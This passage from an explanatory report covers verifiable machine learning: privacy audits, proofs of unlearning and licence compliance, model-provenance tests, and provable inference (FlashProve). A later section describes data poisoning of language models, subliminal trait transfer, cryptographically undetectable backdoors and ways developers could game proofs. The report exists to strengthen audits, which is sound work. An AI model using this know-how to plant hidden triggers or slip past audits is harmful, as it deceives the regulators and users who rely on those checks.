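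An honest bank can solve this by merging each customer's records into one training example before it commits to the data. A dishonest bank can instead add copies of a record to the dataset, which Luck and colleagues describe as an attack on Confidential-DPproof. The bank still clips every gradient and adds the required noise, so the proof that it performed each step correctly is valid, but the customer whose record was copied has far less privacy than the certified level. Shamsabadi and colleagues had suggested extending their system to prove that nobody had manipulated the data before the commitment.

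Requiring the bank to prove that all customer numbers are different wouldn't help, because the bank could give each copy a new number. Luck and colleagues propose that every individual sign their own record with a personal cryptographic key. The bank would then prove that each record has a valid signature from a different key. Someone independent would have to check that the keys belong to real people and that nobody has two. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient version to future research.

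*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes a system with some of the necessary parts: a training proof for linear or logistic regression and a check that each record belongs to an authorised dataset. The system would stop the copying only if whoever authorises the dataset limits each person to one record.

### Audits that can refute a claim

A regulator can also test privacy by attacking the model. Suppose a membership inference attack correctly recognises 30% of the people whose records the bank used and wrongly accuses 1% of the others. If training had been private with $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the first rate could be at most $e$ times the second, or 2.7%. In general, an attack with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR shows that

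$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}},$$

which is about 3.4 in this example. The auditor also has to test enough people to rule out a lucky result.

An audit of this kind can refute a privacy claim but can't prove one, because a better attack might exist. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit by Nasr and colleagues that measured $\varepsilon=1.6$ for a procedure with a proven upper limit of 8. The true value could be anywhere between 1.6 and 8.

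Traditional audits require training the model many times, with and without a chosen record. Newer ones require only one run, in which each of many test records is included or left out by coin toss. Both require access to the training process, which developers of large models rarely give to outsiders.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for auditing a finished model. The auditor needs one set of records known to be in the training data and another known not to be. However, the two sets may also differ in other ways. If the first contains books published before 2020 and the second contains books published after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by their vocabulary, even if the model leaks nothing.

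The method therefore estimates how likely each record is to be in the training data from its content alone. As a simplified example, suppose a book's vocabulary suggests odds of 9 to 1 that it was in the data. If the model's answers raise the odds to 90 to 1, a factor of 10, this suggests an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln10\approx2.3$. If the odds stay at 9 to 1, the attack has revealed no leakage.

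Cebere and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers and on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using computer-generated images and text as the records from outside the training data. Audits that ignored the differences between these records and the training data could overstate leakage. The corrected audits still found measurable leakage in both cases. They work only if the two sets overlap enough and the auditor estimates the odds well. These conditions could be hard to meet for loans if the bank's customers changed a lot after it trained the model.

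An audit is useful even when the bank has a certificate. If the audit shows more leakage about a customer than the certificate allows, one of the certificate's assumptions must be false, perhaps because the dataset contains copies of that customer's record.

### Deleting a customer's record

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, but a model trained on the data may still contain traces of it. Methods of machine unlearning remove a record's influence from a trained model. The bank can retrain the model without the record, which is called exact unlearning, or adjust the existing weights, which takes less computation but is only approximate. Researchers have often judged approximate methods by how close the adjusted weights come to those of a retrained model.

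Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this standard is mistaken, because the same weights can arise with or without a given record. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Two records with gradients 2 and 4 have the same average as two others with gradients 1 and 5. A bank that has to delete the record with gradient 4 could therefore replace the first pair with the second in its training log. Repeating the logged training would give the same weights at every step, so the log would pass a check even though the record no longer appears in it. A standard based on weights would then count the record as deleted, although the bank has not changed the model.

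Thudi and colleagues found such replacements for standard models and datasets. Their results assume that the verifier tolerates a small error at each step and that the bank can choose its batches freely. Forgery would be much harder if the verifier demanded exact matches and fixed the order of the records with a seed derived from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose for training logs. But the weights alone would still not show whether the bank had used the record. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning, like differential privacy, can only be defined as a property of the procedure.

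Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, turn this into a protocol:

1. Whenever the bank adds records, it proves that it trained the model on the committed dataset with an agreed procedure.
2. When a customer asks for deletion, the bank proves that it updated the model with an agreed unlearning procedure.
3. The customer receives a proof that the new dataset doesn't contain their record. A chain of hashes extends this guarantee to later updates, so the bank can't quietly put the record back.

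The protocol was implemented for linear regression, logistic regression and small neural networks. Proving both the training and the unlearning took little more computation than proving the training alone.

The proof shows that the bank ran the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure removes all of the record's influence. Amnesiac unlearning, one of the three procedures tested, subtracts the weight changes that the record directly caused. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record's value. A record of 2 moves it to 1, and a record of 4 then moves it to 2.5. To forget the first record, the bank subtracts its change of 1 and gets 1.5. Training on the second record alone would have given 2, because the first record also affected the size of the second step. A regulator who wants the influence gone completely has to specify retraining without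 the record as the agreed procedure, which is practical for a small loan model.

The bank could also add the deleted data again under an invented customer's name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because a real new customer might have the same data.

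## Licence compliance and the contents of the training data

Customers' deletion rights, copyright law and contracts all limit what the bank may train on. The bank may have bought some of its records from a credit agency under a licence that forbids certain uses. Developers of image and language models train on works by millions of photographers and authors, many of whom never gave permission.

"The model respects licences" is too vague to prove, because it combines several statements that need different evidence. In the table, "base model" means an existing model that the developer trained further.

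| Statement | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| The developer trained on a given work | One record that matches the work, and proof that a training step used it |
| The developer did not train on a given work | The records used in every training step |
| Every record carries a permitted label | The label of every record, and proof that training used no other records |
| The base model's licence allows this derivative | Proof of which model the developer started from, and a reading of its licence |

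### Inclusion and exclusion

Developers often commit to a dataset with a hash tree. They hash every record, then hash the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash is left, which they publish. To show that a photograph is among a million records, the developer reveals the photograph and 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The verifier can then recalculate the published hash.

To show that a photograph is absent, the developer can sort the records by their hashes and prove once that the list is in order. If the photograph's hash is 5,210 and the developer shows that positions 41 and 42 contain 5,187 and 5,233, the photograph can't be anywhere in the list.

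This shows only that the photograph is absent from the committed dataset. A developer could leave it out of that dataset and train on it anyway. A claim of exclusion therefore needs a training proof that covers every step, since random checks could miss data used in only a few steps. Liu and Sharma propose a signed training record that a verifier could use to check for exact matches, whether the claim is inclusion or exclusion, if the verifier trusts the program that signs it.

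If the developer started from a base model, a proof that covers only the later training doesn't rule out that the base model's developer trained on the photograph.

### ZkAudit

ZkAudit, the first full design for such audits, comes from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. It has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training record.
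2. Public random bits determine the order in which training uses the records. This stops the developer from choosing an order that plants hidden behaviour.
3. The developer trains the model from random weights or a public base model, proves every step in zero knowledge, and publishes a commitment to the finished weights.
4. Someone sends an audit function, which is a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs it and publishes the output, with a proof that it ran on the committed data and weights.

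The audit function can be chosen after training, so a photographer who first hears of the model years later can still request an audit. The developer can refuse, and would have good reason to if the function revealed the training data.

In the copyright audit, a neural network converts each training image and the rightsholder's image into lists of numbers called features. The developer then proves that no training image has features too close to those of the rightsholder's image. For flowers-102, which has 1,020 training photographs, the audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. That figure appears to exclude the training proof, which cost at least $282 to keep accuracy within 1% of ordinary training.

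At the same rate, an audit of a billion images would cost about $106 million. Most of this work is presumably calculating the features, which a developer could do once, reusing the results for every later rightsholder.

The proofs require fixed-point arithmetic, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image collections. On flowers-102, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.7%.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against manipulated training data. An auditor needs separate evidence that the input data are genuine and that the developer prepared them correctly. The experiments are also limited as support for copyright claims, because the image classifiers started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs. A clean result for flowers-102 therefore covers the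 1,020 flower photographs but none of the ImageNet ones.

### Exact copies and similar works

A search by hash misses a photograph if the developer has cropped it or changed a single pixel. An audit based on features can find altered copies, but someone has to decide how similar is too similar. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the predicate for a rightsholder's work $w$ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(\phi(x_i),\phi(w))<\tau\quad\text{for every training image } x_i.$$

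In a simplified example, each image has two features, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying the matching features of two images and adding the results gives their similarity.

| Image | Features | Similarity to the photographer's image |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer's image of a rose | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| A cropped copy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Someone else's photograph of the same rose | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
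| A photograph of a car | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |

With $\tau=0.9$, the audit flags the copy but not the other photograph of the rose. With $\tau=0.75$ it flags both, and with $\tau=0.97$ it misses the copy. Two people may lawfully photograph the same rose, so choosing $\tau$ is a legal judgement about how similar a photograph must be to count as a copy. The proof is valid for any threshold, and a developer allowed to choose it will prefer a high one because it flags fewer images.

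Rare errors also add up in a large dataset. If one unrelated image in a million exceeds the threshold, searching 10 million images for one work will produce about ten false matches.

A dishonest developer who knows the feature network in advance could also alter the copied works imperceptibly until they fall below the threshold, much as a gradient attack changes a classifier's decision. ZkAudit offers some protection because the rightsholder can choose the network after the developer has committed to the data.

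### Proofs about labels

Comparing every record with every protected work would be an enormous task, so a verifier might settle for proof that each record has a permitted licence label. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that includes this check in a training proof. The developer commits to each record together with tags for its source, licence and the program that prepared it. A public policy lists the permitted licences, and the developer proves that every training step used only committed records that satisfy the policy.

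The policy can also limit how often training uses each category of data. If $n_{t,c}$ is the number of records from category $c$ in step $t$, the developer proves that

$$\sum_t n_{t,c}\le\gamma_c$$

for each pass through the data. In the experiments, the limit for medical records was 600 per pass. A publisher could use such a quota to license a limited number of uses. The developer can keep secret which records each step used, which adds about 6% to the proving time.

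Akgül and colleagues' design is more useful than their timings. They report 16.8 seconds of proving time per step for a small LoRA addition and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. VeriLoRA needed several times as long, but the two systems are hard to compare because Akgül and colleagues don't name the language model or the proof software when they describe their experiments. Their figures also don't fit together well, since one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, while the reported timings are for passes of 10,000.

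A proof of licence compliance shows that all the training data had permitted licence labels, but not that the labels were correct. A developer who tags a pirated novel as public domain can still produce a valid proof.

Honest developers have the same problem, because the labels they rely on are often missing or wrong. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets back to their creators and compared them with the labels on three popular websites:

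| Website | Licence missing | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The researchers think people who upload datasets often mistake the accompanying code's licence for the data's licence. They could not identify a licence for 30% of the datasets, even after their own search.

Newer audits suggest the problem persists. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 still require anyone who passes on a work to include the licence text and a copyright notice, and reuse without them may fall outside the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found both the text and the notice in only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models labelled with such licences.

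*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence, which normally means that the owner keeps all rights. Where every item had a licence, each type of restrictive term survived to the application in less than 7% of cases. One popular model has an Apache-2.0 label, although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. These figures cover only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

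The same study describes Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under an MIT label. A proof that the dataset carried that label would have been valid but misleading. When authors sued Anthropic, a US court held that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The decisive fact was how the company had obtained its copies, which a training proof does not show.

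A stronger predicate would require a signature instead of a label, similar to the personal signatures that Luck and colleagues propose for customers' records. The licensor would sign the licence together with a hash of the work. An independent party would have to keep a register of who owns which work, because people can also sign licences for works they don't own.

### The base model's licence

Whether a base model's licence allows a derivative depends partly on the law. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LicenseRec, a program that divides a licence's terms into permissions, duties and prohibitions, and reports a conflict if one licence requires something that another forbids. For example, the base model's licence might require anyone who distributes a derivative to publish its source code, while the derivative's own licence prohibits this. For 86.4%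 of the conflicts it found in applications, LicenseRec could suggest a different licence that would resolve them.

A developer could prove in zero knowledge that a licence-checking program found no conflict among the licences it has cryptographically committed to. But the program's rules are one interpretation of the law, and legal experts often find licence terms ambiguous. Many AI licences also prohibit uses such as surveillance, and a proof about training can't show how customers will use the model.

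Licence compliance also depends on which base model, if any, the developer used. A training proof that starts from random weights shows that the developer used none. If the developer offers no proof, the owner of a model can look for evidence that the developer's model derives from it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained independently by comparing their weights. The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since a network works the same if two neurons swap places along with their connections. If the models started from different random weights, neuron 17 in one has no particular relationship to neuron 17 in the other. Further training changes a model's weights but leaves each neuron in its place. The test therefore pairs neurons across the two models by similarity and checks whether paired neurons tend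 to have the same number. For independent models every pairing is equally likely, so a verifier can calculate the exact probability of a false alarm.

Among 210 pairs of models, the test identified all 69 that were related, even when one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. A developer can evade the test by shuffling the neurons. A second version prevents this by first matching neurons between the two models, but its false-alarm rate is supported by experiments and has not been proved.

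Both versions treat two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was trained on the other's output. Neither can therefore be used to enforce a licence that forbids such training.

The owner often can't see the suspect model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the probabilities the suspect model gives to certain texts. A language model's memory of each training text fades, as Choi and colleagues also found, but traces of the training order survive further training. The owner measures how well the suspect model predicts texts from the original training run, then checks whether it predicts texts from later in that run better.

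Suppose the owner trained on ten texts in random order, and the suspect model predicts each one better than the one before. Ten texts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so an independent model would have a one in 3,628,800 chance of matching the owner's order. The real trend is much fainter, so the test uses many more texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of a trend that strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

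This guarantee assumes that the owner reports the true order. A dishonest owner could measure the suspect's predictions first, sort the texts to match, and claim to have trained in that order. An earlier commitment to the order, as in ZkAudit, would prevent this.

The test also shows dependence on a particular training run rather than on particular texts. If another developer trained a model on the same books in a different random order, the test would classify it as independent, so an author can't use the test to show that a model learned from a book.

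### Evidence that a model learned from a work

An author who wants to show that a model was trained on their work usually has only the work and access to the finished model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference, which auditors use to test privacy, can't provide convincing evidence of this.

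To persuade a court, the author has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who had not used the work. This would require models trained in the same way without the work, and the author can't produce those for a large commercial model. Researchers have tried substitutes, but each has a flaw:

- Works newer than the model are certainly not in its training data, but as in privacy audits, their vocabulary may give them away.
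- Unpublished drafts are more similar to the published book. But publication leads other people to review and quote a book, so a model may know the published version better without having trained on the book itself.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests also often flag texts or images that merely resemble the training data. An accused developer could demonstrate this in court. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a method for limiting the share of false accusations, but the method needs data known to be outside the training set for comparison, so the objection about unlike data seems to apply to it too.

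Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. An author can add a random marker to the work before publishing it. Suppose the marker is a nine-digit number, so there are $N=10^9$ possibilities. The author later ranks all of them by how well the model predicts each one in that place. If the developer did not use the marked work, the true number is equally likely to have any rank, so

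$$\Pr[\text{the true number ranks among the top } k]\le\frac{k}{N}.$$

If the marker ranks among the top 1,000, the probability of a false accusation is at most one in a million, whatever other data the developer used. The method doesn't help with works already published without a marker, and a developer could remove markers before training.

A hidden statistical watermark in the work can provide similar evidence. The third option is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which it is extremely unlikely to do unless the passage was in its training data. This doesn't show where the developer got the copy, though, because it may have come from another website that quoted the passage.

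None of these methods can prove exclusion. If a test finds nothing, the model may simply not have memorised the work well enough.

### The European duties

Article 53 of the European AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual works. These duties don't apply to the bank's loan model, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

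The duties took effect in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

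The Act doesn't require cryptographic proofs, but they could support parts of both duties:

| Duty | What a provider could prove | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Training summary | The published totals for each source match the committed dataset | Whether the dataset is complete and the summary detailed enough |
| Respect for opt-outs | No committed record has a source tag on a dated list of opt-outs | Whether the list is complete and the tags are true |
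| Copyright policy | The declared filter ran on every committed record | Whether the policy satisfies the law |

The proofs in the middle column mostly involve counting and looking up tags, so they should take far less computation than proofs of training. To show that it trained the model only on the committed dataset, the provider would also need a proof of training, which nobody can yet produce for a frontier model. In the meantime, the AI Office could ask providers to commit to their data before training, then use inspections or secure hardware to check that the training run used only those data.

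## What one proof implies about other properties, hidden behaviour and the deployed model

A regulator who holds one valid certificate about the loan model will usually want to know more than it proves. A regulator with proof of the model's accuracy may also want to know where the weights came from, and one with proof of the training run may want to know how the model treats applicants. A few of these conclusions follow from the certificate, but most need extra evidence.

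### From a score to a training run

A model's score contains very little information about the model. On an audit set of 10,000 loans, the number of mistakes has only 10,001 possible values, so 14 bits can record it. Even a small model with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each takes up 32,000 bits. Almost every possible model therefore shares its score with an enormous number of others.

These models can have different histories. One bank might train its model on its own records, another might use stolen records, and a third might copy a competitor's weights. If each model makes 500 mistakes on the audit set, all three banks can obtain the same certificate.

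A property is good evidence about a model's history only if other histories would rarely produce it. Many different training runs lead to an error rate of 5%, so a regulator learns almost nothing about the run from that number. If a language model recognises a random marker that an author put in their work, that is good evidence that the developer trained on the work, because a model trained without it would almost never recognise the marker.

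### From a training run to a property

If the regulator has the data, the program, the seed and the starting weights, it can recreate the model and run any test on it. These inputs determine every property of the model, though some properties take too long to calculate.

A zero-knowledge proof of training gives the regulator much less. The statement proved is roughly

$$\text{there are } S \text{ and } h \text{ with } \mathrm{Commit}(S)=c_S,\quad \mathrm{Commit}(h)=c_h,\quad h=\mathrm{Train}(S),$$

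and the regulator sees only the two commitments, $c_S$ and $c_h$. Suppose the bank swaps the labels in its records, so that everyone who repaid counts as a defaulter. The resulting model approves bad borrowers and rejects good ones. But the new commitments look as random as the old ones, and the proof is just as valid.

The regulator can learn more by asking for further proofs about the same commitments, as in ZkAudit. For example, the bank could prove that the committed labels match those held by a credit agency. The regulator would need both this proof and the training proof to conclude that the finished weights came from training on records whose labels match the agency's.

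### When a training proof is empty

If the bank may choose both the program and the data and keep them secret, a training proof doesn't rule out any set of weights, because there is always a program that ignores its data and outputs those weights. If only the program has to be public, the bank can use one that reads the dataset as a list of numbers and copies them into the model as its weights.

Even an ordinary training method leaves the bank a lot of freedom over the resulting model. Suppose the bank wants the score $2x_1-3x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is the share of the past year spent in part-time work. It invents one record with $x=(1,0)$ and outcome 2, and another with $x=(0,1)$ and outcome −3. Linear regression finds the weights with the smallest squared error. The weights 2 and −3 are the only ones that fit both records exactly, so honest training on these records produces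 the model the bank wanted.

A rule that every outcome must be 0 or 1 would block this version of the trick. The bank could still make its model reject everyone in a certain postcode by inventing a few hundred borrowers there who all defaulted. Luck and colleagues exploited the same freedom in their attacks on accuracy audits.

A limit on the program's length reduces this freedom. There are at most $2^L$ programs of exactly $L$ bits, so with the data and the seed fixed, they can produce at most $2^L$ different models. A 100-kilobyte program has only 800,000 bits, so it can't contain the weights of a typical trained network. An image classifier with 10 million 16-bit weights, for example, takes up 160 million bits. But a rule that rejects one postcode fits in a single line of code, so somebody also has to read the program.

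The data are meaningful again if they come from a named source that the bank doesn't control. A credit agency could sign each record, which would stop the bank from inventing borrowers, but the bank could still leave some out. Suppose the agency signed records for 10,000 borrowers in one postcode, of whom 9,000 repaid. If the bank drops 8,900 of those who repaid, only 100 of the remaining 1,100 did, and the model learns a repayment rate of 9% instead of 90%. To prevent this, the agency should also sign the total number of records, and the bank should prove that it used all of them.

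The random seed matters because the bank could repeat the run with many seeds and keep the model it likes best. If an honest run produces some unwanted feature with probability $q$, then

$$\Pr[\text{at least one of } N \text{ runs has the feature}]\le Nq.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the bank has at most a 0.1% chance of finding such a model in 1,000 attempts, but about a 63% chance in a million attempts. If the bank and the regulator generate the seed together and the regulator allows only one attempt, the chance stays at one in a million.

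If all these conditions hold, the regulator can conclude that a known program turned all the records from a named source into this model, without anyone choosing the seed. It can then run the same program on comparable records from other lenders to see what kind of model it usually produces. The results are statistical evidence about the bank's model, and how much they show depends on how similar the records are.

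### Poisoned training data

Even complete knowledge of the training data may not reveal how a model behaves. An outsider can place malicious documents on websites that a developer later scrapes for training data. The developer can then declare the data honestly without knowing that they contain a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of malicious documents however large the training dataset is. A huge dataset therefore offers less protection than it seemed to when attackers were thought to need control of some percentage of the data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text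 as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning.

Spot checks would do little against this. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents. A regulator who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. Replaying random training steps doesn't help either, because the developer carried out every step correctly.

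The main backdoor in these experiments was simple and made the model produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour might take more documents to implant. A developer can also run an automatic filter over the whole dataset and prove that it did so, but the regulator learns only that the declared filter found nothing.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on poisoning, because it restricts the influence of every record, including malicious ones. But the limit weakens with every record an attacker replaces, as it does for a customer with several loans. If an attacker replaces 250 documents and $\varepsilon=1$, the probability of a given behaviour could grow by a factor of up to $e^{250}$, so the certificate is useless as a defence. To bring the factor down to 2.7, the developer would need $\varepsilon=0.004$, far below the values that developers achieve with useful language models.

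### Traits in unrelated data

Training data can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises how they prompted one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats, although the lists contained no references to cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights.

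A regulator who read the complete list of numbers would have no reason to suspect anything. A proof that the developer trained only on those numbers would be valid and seem reassuring.

The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. If that is right, the problem may not arise in other kinds of training, but it would still matter for VeriLoRA, which proves only LoRA training. Outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the effect in the OpenAI models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

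Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait generally passed from one model to the other only when both started from the same base model. A regulator could therefore ask for any machine-generated training data to carry a signed label naming the model that produced it.

### Undetectable backdoors

Poisoning and subliminal learning have been shown in experiments, and better inspection of the finished model might expose their effects. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no practical inspection can detect. Its two main results rest on different assumptions.

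For any classifier, a dishonest developer can build a backdoored version that an inspector who can query the model but not see its weights cannot distinguish from the original in a realistic amount of time. The developer keeps a secret key and can use it to change almost any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the developer wants. This result assumes only that unforgeable digital signatures exist, an assumption that most internet security already relies on.

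The other result covers inspectors who see all the weights and the training data. It applies to narrower classes of model, including networks that use random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. It assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended this kind of result to a broader class of networks, but they had to assume that there is a powerful way to scramble programs and hide how they work.

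A regulator therefore can't rule out a backdoor just by examining the model, however skilled its inspectors are. This doesn't show that any particular model has a backdoor, or that ordinary training could produce one by accident.

Despite the theorem, a valid robustness certificate that the regulator already holds still rules out a trigger inside the certified region, because every input there gets the same decision. Getting the certificate is the difficulty. In the backdoored random-feature models, almost every input has a close neighbour with a different decision, so a sound tool must refuse to certify these models. If the tool readily certified clean versions of the same models, anyone could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A practical tool must therefore almost always fail on the clean versions too, at least for regions large enough to include the backdoor's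 changes.

A training proof can help rule out some backdoors. In the random-feature construction, the dishonest developer follows the training procedure on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the bank could supply its own random numbers, a proof of the whole run would therefore be valid even for the backdoored model. This construction fails if the numbers have to come from a seed that the bank and the regulator generated together, but a developer could still plant a backdoor through the data.

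Another defence removes the effect of a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 that this works when the true relationship between inputs and answers is simple enough, for example close to linear. Suppose the right score is twice an applicant's income, $f(x)=2x$. To score an income of 3, the regulator's software picks a random number such as 10 and runs the model on 3 + 10 = 13 and on 10. If the outputs are 26 and 20, the difference gives the correct score of 6. The software never runs the model on the input that the applicant prepared, so a hidden trigger in that input has no effect. The relationship between a question and a good answer in ordinary language is much more complex.

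In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built practical detectors by training simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models with deliberately planted backdoors. The classifiers could almost perfectly predict when these models were about to misbehave. But nobody had designed those backdoors to evade such a detector, whereas the theorems cover developers who do their best to hide a backdoor.

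### From one property to another

Sometimes a proof of one property does imply something about another. If a training procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, a single record has little influence on the model, so the model can't do much better on its training records than on new ones. For records drawn independently from $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_D(h)]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}_{S}(h)]+\delta,$$

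where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draw of the training set $S$ and the randomness in training. If training error averages 5% and $\varepsilon=0.55$, the average error on new applicants is at most 8.7%. With $\varepsilon=2.92$ the limit is about 93%, which is useless. The inequality also requires the records to be a genuine random sample, so it gives no protection against a bank that invents them.

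A verifier can also combine proofs of different properties if they concern the same commitment. Suppose the model decides 95% of 1,000 applications correctly and has robustness certificates for 90% of them. At most 5% of the decisions are wrong and at most 10% lack a certificate, so at least 85% are both correct and stable. If the bank instead shows an accuracy proof for one model and a fairness proof for another, the regulator can't conclude that either model has both properties. The regulator only needs to compare the two models' fingerprints to detect this.

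Training a model for one property can damage another. Strengthening robustness and strengthening privacy each reduced accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, and other properties can suffer too. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed such effects in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* and suggest that overfitting and memorisation explain many of them.

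Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that training for robustness can make a model leak more about its training data, increasing a membership inference attack's advantage over guessing by a factor of up to 4.5. In the same year, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that differentially private training made a classifier much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones.

This loss of fairness arises partly because private training shortens large gradients. Suppose 80 records from group A each push a weight up by 1, and 20 from group B each push it down by 4. The pushes cancel, so the weight doesn't move. If the program shortens every push to at most 1, group B's total falls from 80 to 20 while group A's stays at 80, so the weight moves in group A's favour even though the same rule applied to everyone. The added noise also tends to obscure patterns that appear in only a few records.

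These conflicts don't make any certificate false, but if a regulator requires only a privacy certificate, the bank may give up some accuracy or fairness to get it. The regulator should therefore set minimum standards for accuracy and fairness too.

### FlashProve

All these certificates concern a committed model. Customers get answers from whatever model the provider runs, and they can't tell from an answer which model produced it. A routing service could save money by substituting a cheaper model, and an intruder could alter the replies. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that proof of which version is running would let an auditor check whether earlier test results still apply.

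In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that provides such proofs for large language models. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send in a single message. The architecture is public but the weights stay secret.

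Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The proof covers only the parts of the model that ran, and also checks that the model chose the right parts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| Step | Time or size |
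|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving, on one H100 graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Proving speed depends on handling many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports about 17 tokens per second for one request at a time.

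The absolute cost is modest. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. At $2 per processor-hour, a proof costs about half a cent, and a million proofs cost around $5,000. A provider could also commit to all its replies and prove only a random sample chosen by customers. If another model produced 1% of the replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies.

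Anthropic is working on this problem, and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for verifying the output of large language models. If customers trust the chip maker, providers can also use secure hardware to identify a model, which takes far less computation.

### The limits of FlashProve

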